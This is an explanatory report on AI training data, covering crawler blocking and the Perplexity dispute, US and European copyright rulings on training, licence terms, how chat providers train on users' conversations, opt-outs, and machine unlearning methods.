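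In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of changing network addresses and posing as an ordinary browser to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking it. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* notes that Perplexity disputed the claims. Perplexity argued that its assistant fetched pages to answer users' questions, which it did not regard as crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. More traffic data cannot settle the first argument, which is about whether robots.txt should apply to live requests at all.

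### Who bears the cost of blocking

*Consent in Crisis* warned that publishers trying to stop commercial training also shut out archives and researchers. An owner can write a separate rule for an archive, but the same archive may supply both researchers and commercial developers. Common Crawl, for example, provides data to academics and small developers who cannot afford to crawl the web themselves, but many commercial models are also trained on it. In the FT Strategies sample, 68.6% of publishers blocked Common Crawl's crawler, making it the most blocked of all.

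Some publishers now block every bot they have not approved. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Reuters and Time switched to this approach in May 2026. When the publisher People Inc. did the same, the number of user agents it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to over 30,000. This approach would block a university's new crawler along with the scrapers until someone asked for an exception. Reuters' approved list includes crawlers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, companies that can offer traffic or payment in return.

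In Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker argue that crawlers that combine search and training give established search companies an unfair advantage, because few sites can realistically refuse them, and that this encourages newer competitors to evade blocks.

Rights holders reply that producing and serving content costs money, whether the reader is a person or a bot. Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, gives its content away but has complained that bots account for 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content*. Reuters' Alphonse Hardel says that even a non-binding robots.txt rule encourages AI companies to discuss access. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. argues that blocks are worthwhile even when scrapers get through, because the scrapers are delayed and must pay for disguised connections,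 which reduces their profits.

This argument is most convincing for publishers with a lot of content to sell. Reuters, for example, already has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* cautions that smaller publishers lack that leverage, and that blocking can reduce their visibility in AI search without getting AI companies to negotiate.

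## Copyright rulings and licences for training data

A clinic that blocked crawlers too late may still have a copyright claim. The doctor's guide has been under copyright since she wrote it, and a company that copies it needs permission or a legal exception. Judges disagree about when AI training qualifies for an exception, and their rulings depend partly on how the developer obtained the text and what the product does.

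### Four acts and four factors

To train a model on the guide, a developer acquires a copy, by crawling the clinic's page or downloading someone else's collection, and keeps it for one training run or indefinitely. The trained model may later produce output that resembles the guide. The law can treat acquisition, storage, training and output differently, so a developer may have been free to train on a book and still owe money for how it got the copy.

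In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new;
- the nature of the work, since copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing;
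- how much of the work the user copied, compared with what the purpose required;
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The factors have no fixed weights, and the party claiming fair use must prove it. The first and fourth usually decide the case.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had collected while developing Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, including Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

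In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, because he considered it highly transformative. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, so he did not have to rule on output. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books, since it had paid for each one and replaced it with a single digital copy. But he refused to excuse the library of pirated books, which he treated as a separate use that the later training could not justify. Anthropic had meant to keep those books as a permanent, general-purpose collection, and it kept some even after deciding not to train on them.

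The case was heading for a trial over the pirated copies when the parties settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees are deducted. By mid-April, copyright owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works.

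Both sides had reason to settle. The notice sent to class members gave possible damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, which comes to between about $96 million and $72 billion for the whole list. The authors could also have lost at trial, and the judge noted that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might have faced constitutional objections.

The settlement covers only listed books that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and whose owners registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. It would not cover the doctor's web page. Owners of unlisted works kept all their claims. Owners of listed works gave up claims over the past pirating and copying of their books at any stage before AI output, but kept claims over the output itself and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

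Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. Some objectors wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete models or to require attribution in Claude's answers, but the judge found that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic also represented that none of the LibGen or PiLiMi books were in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If so, it paid $1.5 billion for acquiring and keeping books that it had not used to train those models.

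The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* calls the agreement a landmark, which is accurate as to the amount. The settlement has little force as a precedent on training because it decides no legal question. It also means that no appeal court will review Alsup's fair-use ruling in this case. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals followed the final approval, but those challenge the settlement rather than the fair-use ruling.

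### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same district. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found fair use, but his reasoning was much more favourable to authors.

Alsup assessed the building of a pirated library separately from the training, whereas Chhabria considered the downloads in light of their ultimate purpose, which was to train Llama. Under Chhabria's approach, a pirated source counts against the developer but doesn't necessarily decide the case.

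Alsup and Chhabria disagreed more sharply about competition from AI-written books. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had complained that Claude would produce a flood of rival works. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria thought the comparison did not fit, because one person can use a model to produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort. His theory, known as market dilution, is that these books could depress sales of the originals even if none of them copied a sentence. He expected typical romance and spy novels to be more vulnerable than the work of well-known authors.

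Meta won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning that the theory could defeat fair use in a better-developed case. Such evidence may be hard to gather, because an author would have to show that AI-written books had taken sales, and a developer would surely reply that a model trained only on out-of-copyright novels could also produce cheap fiction. The theory also faces a legal objection, since it counts harm from books that copy no protected expression, and copyright has traditionally left authors free to compete by borrowing one another's styles and ideas. Chhabria answered that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the developer's copying, and here the developer has copied whole books to make the competing product.

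### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that publishes judicial opinions with headnotes, which are its editors' summaries of points of law. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool. According to Legal 500, Thomson Reuters declined to license its content, and ROSS then obtained training material through a contractor.

The contractor prepared about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six relevant judicial opinions, and used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The tool learned from these memos to match users' questions with passages in about 10 million opinions, as National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* describes. It never showed users the headnotes or wrote text of its own.

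In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Delaware revised parts of its 2023 decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), the judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair.

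The judges found the use commercial. They also found it "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law. ROSS argued that its copying was only an intermediate step. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that courts excuse such copying when a developer needs it to reach unprotected material, such as the functional code that makes two programs compatible. ROSS could have worked from the judicial opinions, which are free to copy, but the headnotes were easier to use. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The headnotes' factual nature slightly favoured ROSS, but its copying of whole headnotes did not.

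On the fourth factor, the judges found harm to both the legal research market, where ROSS intended to replace Westlaw, and the market for licensing headnotes as training data, which they described as "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was using its headnotes to train its own search products but had not licensed them to other AI developers. The court held that the lack of outside licences did not disprove that such a market existed.

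This was the first federal appellate ruling on fair use in AI training, but it does not settle the question for chatbots. In footnote 7, the judges distinguished ROSS's tool from generative models, which can produce original expression. National Law Review suggests that developers of generative models may therefore fare better on the first fair use factor. A general-purpose assistant is also a less direct replacement for any one source than ROSS was for Westlaw. The ruling seems most useful to copyright owners whose competitors train on their work to build the same kind of product. Trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must follow it, while those in New York and California need not. The case now returns to Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues.

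Some academics think the Delaware court was wrong. Eric Goldman, a law professor, argued in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling* (2025) that a use is about as transformative as it can be when its output contains none of the copied material. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) also calls the ruling on this point puzzling. The Third Circuit put more weight on the tool's purpose. By that reasoning, a developer gains little from hiding the copied text if its product does the same job as the original.

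### Does a lost training fee count as harm?

Counting unpaid licence fees as market harm in a fair use case creates what lawyers call the circularity problem. For example, a publisher might charge $100,000 for the right to train on its archive, and a developer might train without paying. The developer owed that fee only if the training was not fair use, so a court that rejects fair use because the publisher lost $100,000 has assumed the answer to the question before it.

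Both California judges refused to count such fees. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) quotes Alsup's conclusion that a market for licensing books as training data "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Chhabria called the existence of the market irrelevant, since every fair use deprives the owner of a licence fee. A critic who quotes a novel in a review, for example, doesn't harm the novelist by not paying for the quotation. Goldman would require the owner to show that a real licensing market existed, because a developer cannot disprove the possibility of a future one.

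The reply begins with the statute, which requires courts to consider the *potential* market. If lost fees never counted, a company could avoid a new kind of fee by copying before the market formed. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in New York, addressed this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about researchers photocopying journal articles. It counted lost fees, but only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That limit excludes purely imaginary fees, and publishers can now point to developers who pay for training data.

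But the same court ruled in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) that a copyright owner cannot block a transformative use just by offering to license it. That case concerned small reproductions of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead.

These decisions can be reconciled if courts settle the first fair use factor before the fourth. Baker Botts suggests that once a court finds training transformative, licensing evidence may become irrelevant, at least under the California approach. If the use is barely transformative, as in *ROSS*, that evidence may decide the fourth factor. The Third Circuit did not discuss circularity, so it has not endorsed this reading, and National Law Review treats the point as open for highly transformative generative models. The reading is attractive because it gives owners a fee only where they already have a strong claim to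 control the use. However, it depends heavily on the term "transformative", which judges have applied to model training in quite different ways.

Even where licensing evidence counts, it can be hard to interpret. A developer may pay to avoid being sued, or because the deal includes live access to new articles, so the price doesn't show what training alone was worth. Baker Botts expects arguments like those over royalties in patent cases, where courts ask whether an earlier licence is comparable and how far the threat of litigation affected its price.

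### The New York cases against OpenAI

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors and news publishers, including the New York Times. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works.

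The US government has sided with OpenAI on training. It told Judge Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* (Eslinger, 2026). The government's filing relied on *Bartz*, but Stein is free to disagree with both the filing and that ruling.

In a brief of 23 October, OpenAI argued that training on news articles was transformative and that ChatGPT rarely repeats them. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The court had ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of that size. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that it did so partly because even chats that reproduce no article may show whether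 ChatGPT competes with the publishers. The expert's figure, if it holds up, weakens the claim that readers use ChatGPT to get copies of articles, but it doesn't measure how often a paraphrase replaced a visit to the newspaper's site.

PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' brief of the same day, which argues that neither training nor live retrieval is fair use and that the publishers never gave OpenAI an implied licence to copy their articles. Stein could rule differently on training and retrieval. A user may read a close summary of an article seconds after ChatGPT fetches it, which could change the outcome of the first and fourth fair use factors for retrieval.

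In April 2025, Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over AI summaries of its articles. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) quotes his finding that the summaries were "not substantially similar, qualitatively or quantitatively" to the originals. They differed in style, length and sentence structure, and often presented the facts as bullet points. Six months later, he let novelists proceed with a similar claim over detailed summaries of their plots and characters. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in a news report, but it can protect invented characters and events, so a summary of a novel can copy more protected material. Diab argues that a summary that resembles its source might still be fair use, because AI summary tools change how people search and compare sources. No court had ruled on that argument when he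 wrote in February 2026.

Outsiders have filed an unusual number of briefs. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November. Publishers' groups, record companies and actors' and screenwriters' unions back the plaintiffs, while the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several technology trade groups back OpenAI and Microsoft. Some briefs address disputes from the earlier cases. Rijo reports that several argue against the theory of market dilution. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency says it advocates no outcome, but it argues that training licences are workable, which Hendrix observes favours the plaintiffs. As of 11 November, Stein had not ruled.

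### European rulings

European law has no general defence like fair use. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved that right. A crawler signal can therefore have legal effect in Europe if it counts as a valid reservation. Those who copy works under this exception may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot refuse.

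The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while compiling a dataset of images and captions. The photo agency's website had forbidden automated downloading in ordinary English. In December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION, partly because that wording was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Language models may now be able to interpret it easily, so the same wording might count as a refusal today. The ruling concerned the making of a dataset and did not decide whether a company may train a commercial model on one.

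GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in a Munich court over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the court held that the model contained the lyrics in a form that amounted to a copy, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover it. The court reasoned that the exception allows copying to prepare and analyse training data, but not lasting copies inside the finished model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

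A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, but she later allowed Getty to appeal on the point.

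The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The Munich judges saw near-exact lyrics produced by ChatGPT, while the English judge found that the weights contained no copies. If infringement depends on what a model has memorised, a developer could train on two works in the same way and infringe the copyright in only one. EU courts may get more guidance from *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 how copyright applies to a chatbot's training and to answers that draw on press articles.

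### What a training licence specifies

Licences let the parties agree on much of what the courts have left open. Most are confidential, but companies and authors have disclosed some terms.

| Term | What the parties must settle | Disclosed example |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Which titles or archives, and whether new material is included | HarperCollins offered selected older nonfiction books to an AI company in 2024, and each author could decline |
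| Uses | Training, live retrieval, display to users, or several of these | Amazon's 2025 deal with the New York Times covers model training and the display of summaries and short excerpts |
| Output | How much of a work the model may repeat | HarperCollins set limits of 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book |
| Duration | How long the developer may use the text | Three years for the HarperCollins books |
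| Payment | A flat fee, a price per work or recurring payments | $5,000 per HarperCollins book, shared equally by author and publisher |

A developer also needs to know that the seller has the right to license the text. Older publishing contracts rarely mention AI training, which may be why HarperCollins asked its authors individually. Developers have another reason to be careful about suppliers, because the court in *ROSS* attributed the contractor's copying to ROSS. National Law Review advises developers to have suppliers warrant the source of their data and promise to cover the cost of any claims.

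What happens when the licence ends is harder to write into a contract. The developer can delete the text files, and the contract can require proof that it has also deleted backups and contractors' copies. A model trained during the term, however, still reflects the text after the files are gone. The parties could let the developer keep using that model but not train new ones on the text. They could also set a date after which the developer must withdraw the model, or make it pay for as long as the model stays in service.

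Developers have good reason to insist on keeping their models after a licence expires, since one model may depend on thousands of licences that expire at different times. For the publisher, this turns a three-year licence into permanent permission for every model trained in those three years. The contract should also define what counts as a new model. A developer might adjust the old weights slightly and release them under another name, or train a successor on text that the old model generated. Neither step requires using the publisher's files again, so a clause that only forbids further use of the files would not prevent either.

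## When users' conversations and posts become training data

An AI provider can collect what its users type without a crawler, because every conversation passes through its servers. Suppose the employee who received the medical letter pastes it into an assistant on her personal account and asks what the test result means. Her chat may become training data, depending on the provider's terms and on settings she may never have opened.

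### From the chat to the training set

Whether OpenAI trains on a ChatGPT conversation depends first on the type of account. By default, it does not train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, although an organisation can choose to share it. On a personal account, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company can use chats to train models unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone".

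If the setting is on, a person may read the chat. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) also describes review by people and automated tools. If a user opts out of training at OpenAI, staff and contractors don't read their chats to improve models, but may still read them to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters.

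Providers also try to separate chats from the people who wrote them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. But removing the account details leaves the employee's name in the letter she pasted, and it makes the chat harder to delete. If she deletes her Gemini activity, Google still keeps already reviewed chats for up to three years, because it no longer connects them to her account. OpenAI also exempts chats it has already de-identified from deletion.

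### Terms for personal and business accounts

Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reports that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out then. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?*, a secondary summary from June 2026, lists an objection form for the EU, the UK and Brazil but no general opt-out elsewhere. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's privacy policy also covers feedback to the AI and what other people tell the AI about a user.

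| Provider | Does it train on personal chats? | What feedback can add | How long it keeps chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | The whole conversation, which it keeps for up to five years | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Consumer training terms do not apply |
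| Google | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | The last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep activity off | 18 months by default, 72 hours with Keep activity off, up to three years after human review | Different terms may apply |
| Meta | Yes, with an objection form in some regions | Facebook's policy covers feedback | No future training on chats the user deletes | Revised terms paused in November 2026 |

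The Meta entries are based partly on statements from 2024. MPG ONE's *Does Anthropic train on your data?* quotes Anthropic's commercial terms for business customers, under which the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

### What an opt-out covers

Turning training off mainly affects new conversations. OpenAI promises not to train on these, but the setting does not delete saved chats, and archiving a chat has no effect on training. Turning training off also does not change a model that has already learned from earlier chats. Deleting an old chat that is still stored is a more direct way to keep it out of future training. Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations in future training, and Meta has said the same about deleted chats and public posts.

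Companies can still train on several kinds of data after a user opts out. Feedback is the easiest to miss. If the employee clicks thumbs down because ChatGPT misread her test result, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the letter. Gemini feedback can include files and content from connected apps that appeared in the last day's chats.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that help enforce its rules. Google's activity setting does not control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on additional context from users' coding environments.

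Anthropic's training data excludes the raw content that Claude retrieves through connectors, but may include anything the user copies into the chat. If the employee had let Claude fetch the letter from her mailbox, the original text would have stayed out of the training data, though Claude's summary of it would presumably still count as part of the conversation.

Providers may use chats for purposes other than training. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads in most regions. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

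### Memory and temporary chats

On ChatGPT, memory and training have separate settings. If the employee left memory on and turned training off, ChatGPT could save a note about her condition for later conversations, but OpenAI would keep her new chats out of training. If she reversed the settings, ChatGPT would not use the chat to personalise later answers, but OpenAI might train a future model on it.

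Gemini's controls are also separate, but more closely connected. Its Memory feature draws on chats saved in the user's activity record. Turning off the Keep activity setting keeps new chats out of that record, so it probably also limits what Memory can use. Instructions the user explicitly saved remain until she deletes them.

Temporary chats keep a single conversation out of training without changing the user's main setting. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat does not create or update memories, but it can read existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. If the user later saves the chat, their usual training and memory settings apply, so saving a chat to keep a useful answer could remove much of its privacy protection.

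Google does not train on Gemini's temporary chats or use them for personalisation, and normally keeps them for 72 hours. OpenAI may keep its temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic does not use its equivalent, incognito chats, to improve its models, even if the user has allowed this for other chats.

### A walkthrough of six assistants

In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the privacy controls on Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi between November 2024 and January 2025. They read each platform's policies, then went through its interface as signed-out, free and, where available, paying users. They held short conversations containing details such as a name and a job, then tried the controls for viewing, editing, deleting and sharing that data. They used a second account to see what the recipient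 of a shared chat could do.

Most controls affected only one copy or one part of the data. For example, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete any memory drawn from it, and deleting a shared Gemini chat left its public link working. When a recipient continued a shared ChatGPT conversation, the platform saved the whole session to the recipient's account. The recipient's training setting would presumably apply to that copy, so the original user's opt-out might not cover everything she had written.

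The researchers found training opt-outs only on ChatGPT and Gemini. At the time, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had enabled it, so most Claude users had nothing to opt out of, and the lack of an opt-out did not mean they had less protection. Claude's terms have since changed, and the other platforms' screens may have too.

An expert walkthrough can show that a control exists and how many steps it takes to reach, but not whether ordinary users notice it, understand it or want to change it. Li and colleagues knew what to look for, whereas earlier research they cite found that users of conventional platforms struggled to find the right settings page and to understand opt-outs. The researchers also excluded material on undocumented mechanisms because a walkthrough cannot verify what a company does with data on its servers. For the same reason, their method cannot show whether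 a company honours a user's settings.

### Whether an opt-out is consent

Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms shows why people disagree about defaults. In August, the company announced that it would ask users of Claude Free, Pro and Max whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide. After that, they could not keep using Claude until they chose, but they could refuse training. The terms covered new chats and any old ones that users resumed. If users agreed to training, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days.

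Anthropic presented the policy change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy allowed training unless the user disabled it. Both descriptions have some truth. Anthropic asked users directly, which is better than only changing a policy page they might not read. But someone who clicked through quickly without disabling the setting would have allowed training without really considering it.

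Providers argue that training on users' conversations improves their products. Anthropic says it helps models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and helps its safety systems flag fewer harmless chats. This is plausible, since real conversations reveal mistakes that a company's own tests may miss. If training were off by default, providers would probably receive far fewer chats, from a less representative group of users.

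Critics reply that this explains why companies want the data but doesn't justify treating a user's silence as permission. Li and colleagues cite a long line of research that criticises privacy policies as vague, misleading and easy to ignore. A low opt-out rate wouldn't show how many users approve, because some people leave a setting on without knowing about it. It would be more informative to ask users directly, with neither answer preselected, and compare the results.

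The critics' case seems strongest when users who refuse training also lose something unrelated to it. On a personal Gemini account, turning off Keep activity also disconnects Google Workspace apps such as Gmail. If the employee wants Gemini to search her personal email, she must leave on the setting that allows Google to train on her chats. Google could avoid this by offering a training switch that does not affect connected apps.

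In the EU and the UK, Google cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis for this training. Under data protection law, this basis lets a company process people's personal data without asking permission, unless their interests outweigh its own. Users may have a right to object. Google does rely on consent for Memory and for using audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services.

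### Public posts and Meta's terms of service

Meta's training data also includes public content from its platforms. ABC Color's *Brasil exige a Meta suspensión “inmediata” de uso de datos de usuarios* (2024) reports that Meta paused its plan to train on posts in the EU in June 2024, after complaints in eleven countries. In July, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on personal data there. The authority criticised the information Meta had given users and the "excessive obstacles" to objecting.

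The order also protected people who did not use Meta's platforms, according to Swissinfo's *Autoridade brasileira suspende nova política de privacidade da Meta no país*. Meta replied that its approach complied with Brazilian law and that it was more transparent than many companies that train on public content.

Even an objection that Meta accepts has limits. In a copy of its objection form, Meta promises not to use the person's public information or AI chats for future model development. But it may still use photos of them that other people share publicly, or public posts that mention them. Someone with several accounts may need to submit several forms, because each objection covers only accounts linked in the same Accounts Centre.

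A 2026 dispute over Meta's business terms raised the question of consent more sharply, although it concerned news publishers rather than users' chats. Gazeta's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* reports that the new terms would have let Meta copy and analyse articles, photographs and videos from publishers' own websites. Publishers had to accept the terms to keep using Meta's platforms. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, describes the terms as part of a standard-form contract, which one party writes and the other can only accept or reject.

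Three Brazilian media associations sued Meta, and on 3 November a São Paulo court granted a preliminary injunction. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* quotes Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem, who called the demand for free content "a manifest abuse of rights". He barred Meta from collecting the publishers' material for AI training and from penalising those that rejected the terms, and set a fine of one million reais for each day it failed to comply. A Norwegian court had temporarily suspended the same terms on 28 October at the request of ten media groups.

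Meta disputed the publishers' reading of its new terms. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the terms were meant to gather accurate product information for advertising and recommendations, not to take journalism for AI training, according to Mediafax's *Justiția din Brazilia interzice companiei Meta să folosească articole de presă*. Later that week, Meta announced that the terms would not take effect on 20 November as planned, according to TNOnline's *Meta adia regra que permite uso de conteúdo jornalístico por IA* (2026).

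The publishers had less choice than Claude's users did in 2025, because they could not refuse Meta's terms and keep their accounts. But the Brazilian ruling is provisional and rests on the publishers' copyright and the contract as well as on consent, so it may not help someone who objects to the use of her chats. The judge ruled before hearing Meta's defence because the terms were due to take effect within weeks, and he accepted that the harm would be irreversible once Meta had trained on the articles.

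## Removing data from a trained model

There is a technical basis for the São Paulo judge's view that the harm would be irreversible once Meta had trained on the articles. Deleting the doctor's guide from a dataset leaves its influence in the weights of any model already trained on it. The provider must retrain the model or edit its weights to remove that influence.

### Memorised text

A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. It calculated the probability that a model would continue a passage with its exact next 50 tokens. A high probability is hard to explain without memorisation, because even a model that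 gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The model had no access to copies of these books, so the text must have been encoded in its weights.

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that popular books were easier to recover from the Llama 3 70B family, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. The doctor's guide, which appears on one clinic's page and perhaps a forum, is less likely to be recoverable than a famous novel. Still, the guide may have influenced a model even if the model cannot recite it.

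### What counts as removal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the altered model is indistinguishable from one trained without the data. A provider could claim success as soon as its model stops reciting the guide, but they consider that standard too weak.

Call the full training data D and the part to remove F, the forget set. The comparison is with a model trained from scratch on D \ F, which means everything in D except F. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares the range of models that each procedure could produce, and how likely each one is. Exact unlearning requires these two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a stated tolerance. In one common version, every set of possible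 outcomes S must satisfy

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an answer that retrained models give 10% of the time could appear between about 9% and 11% of the time after unlearning.

A model that never saw the guide could still explain the test result, because other texts contain the same facts, so a model that refuses every question about the test would fail this standard. A model can also fail after it stops reproducing the removed data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to maths problems. It might stop reproducing the solutions but keep the general skill they taught, which is acceptable only if a model trained without them would have that skill too.

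The provider must also know exactly what F contains. For the guide, F should include the forum's copy and any questions and answers generated from it, which the provider can find only if it kept good provenance records. A request to forget a person or a topic does not identify a set of files. Yoon and colleagues treat such requests as policies about what a model should say, and would use a different term for them.

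### Retraining part of a model

The surest way to achieve exact unlearning is to train again without the guide. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made this cheaper by preparing for deletions before training:

1. Split the data into S parts, called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, sharing nothing between them.
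3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone requests a deletion, remove the item and retrain only the model for that shard.

With ten shards, one deletion means retraining on about a tenth of the data. The saving shrinks when a provider handles several requests together. If ten requests fall on the shards at random, each misses a given shard with probability 0.9, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The expected number of affected shards is therefore 10(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5.

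| Requests handled together | Expected shards to retrain, out of 10 | Saving compared with one full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 59% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 12% |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4% |

The last row fits the experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, in which the time saving disappeared above about three requests per shard.

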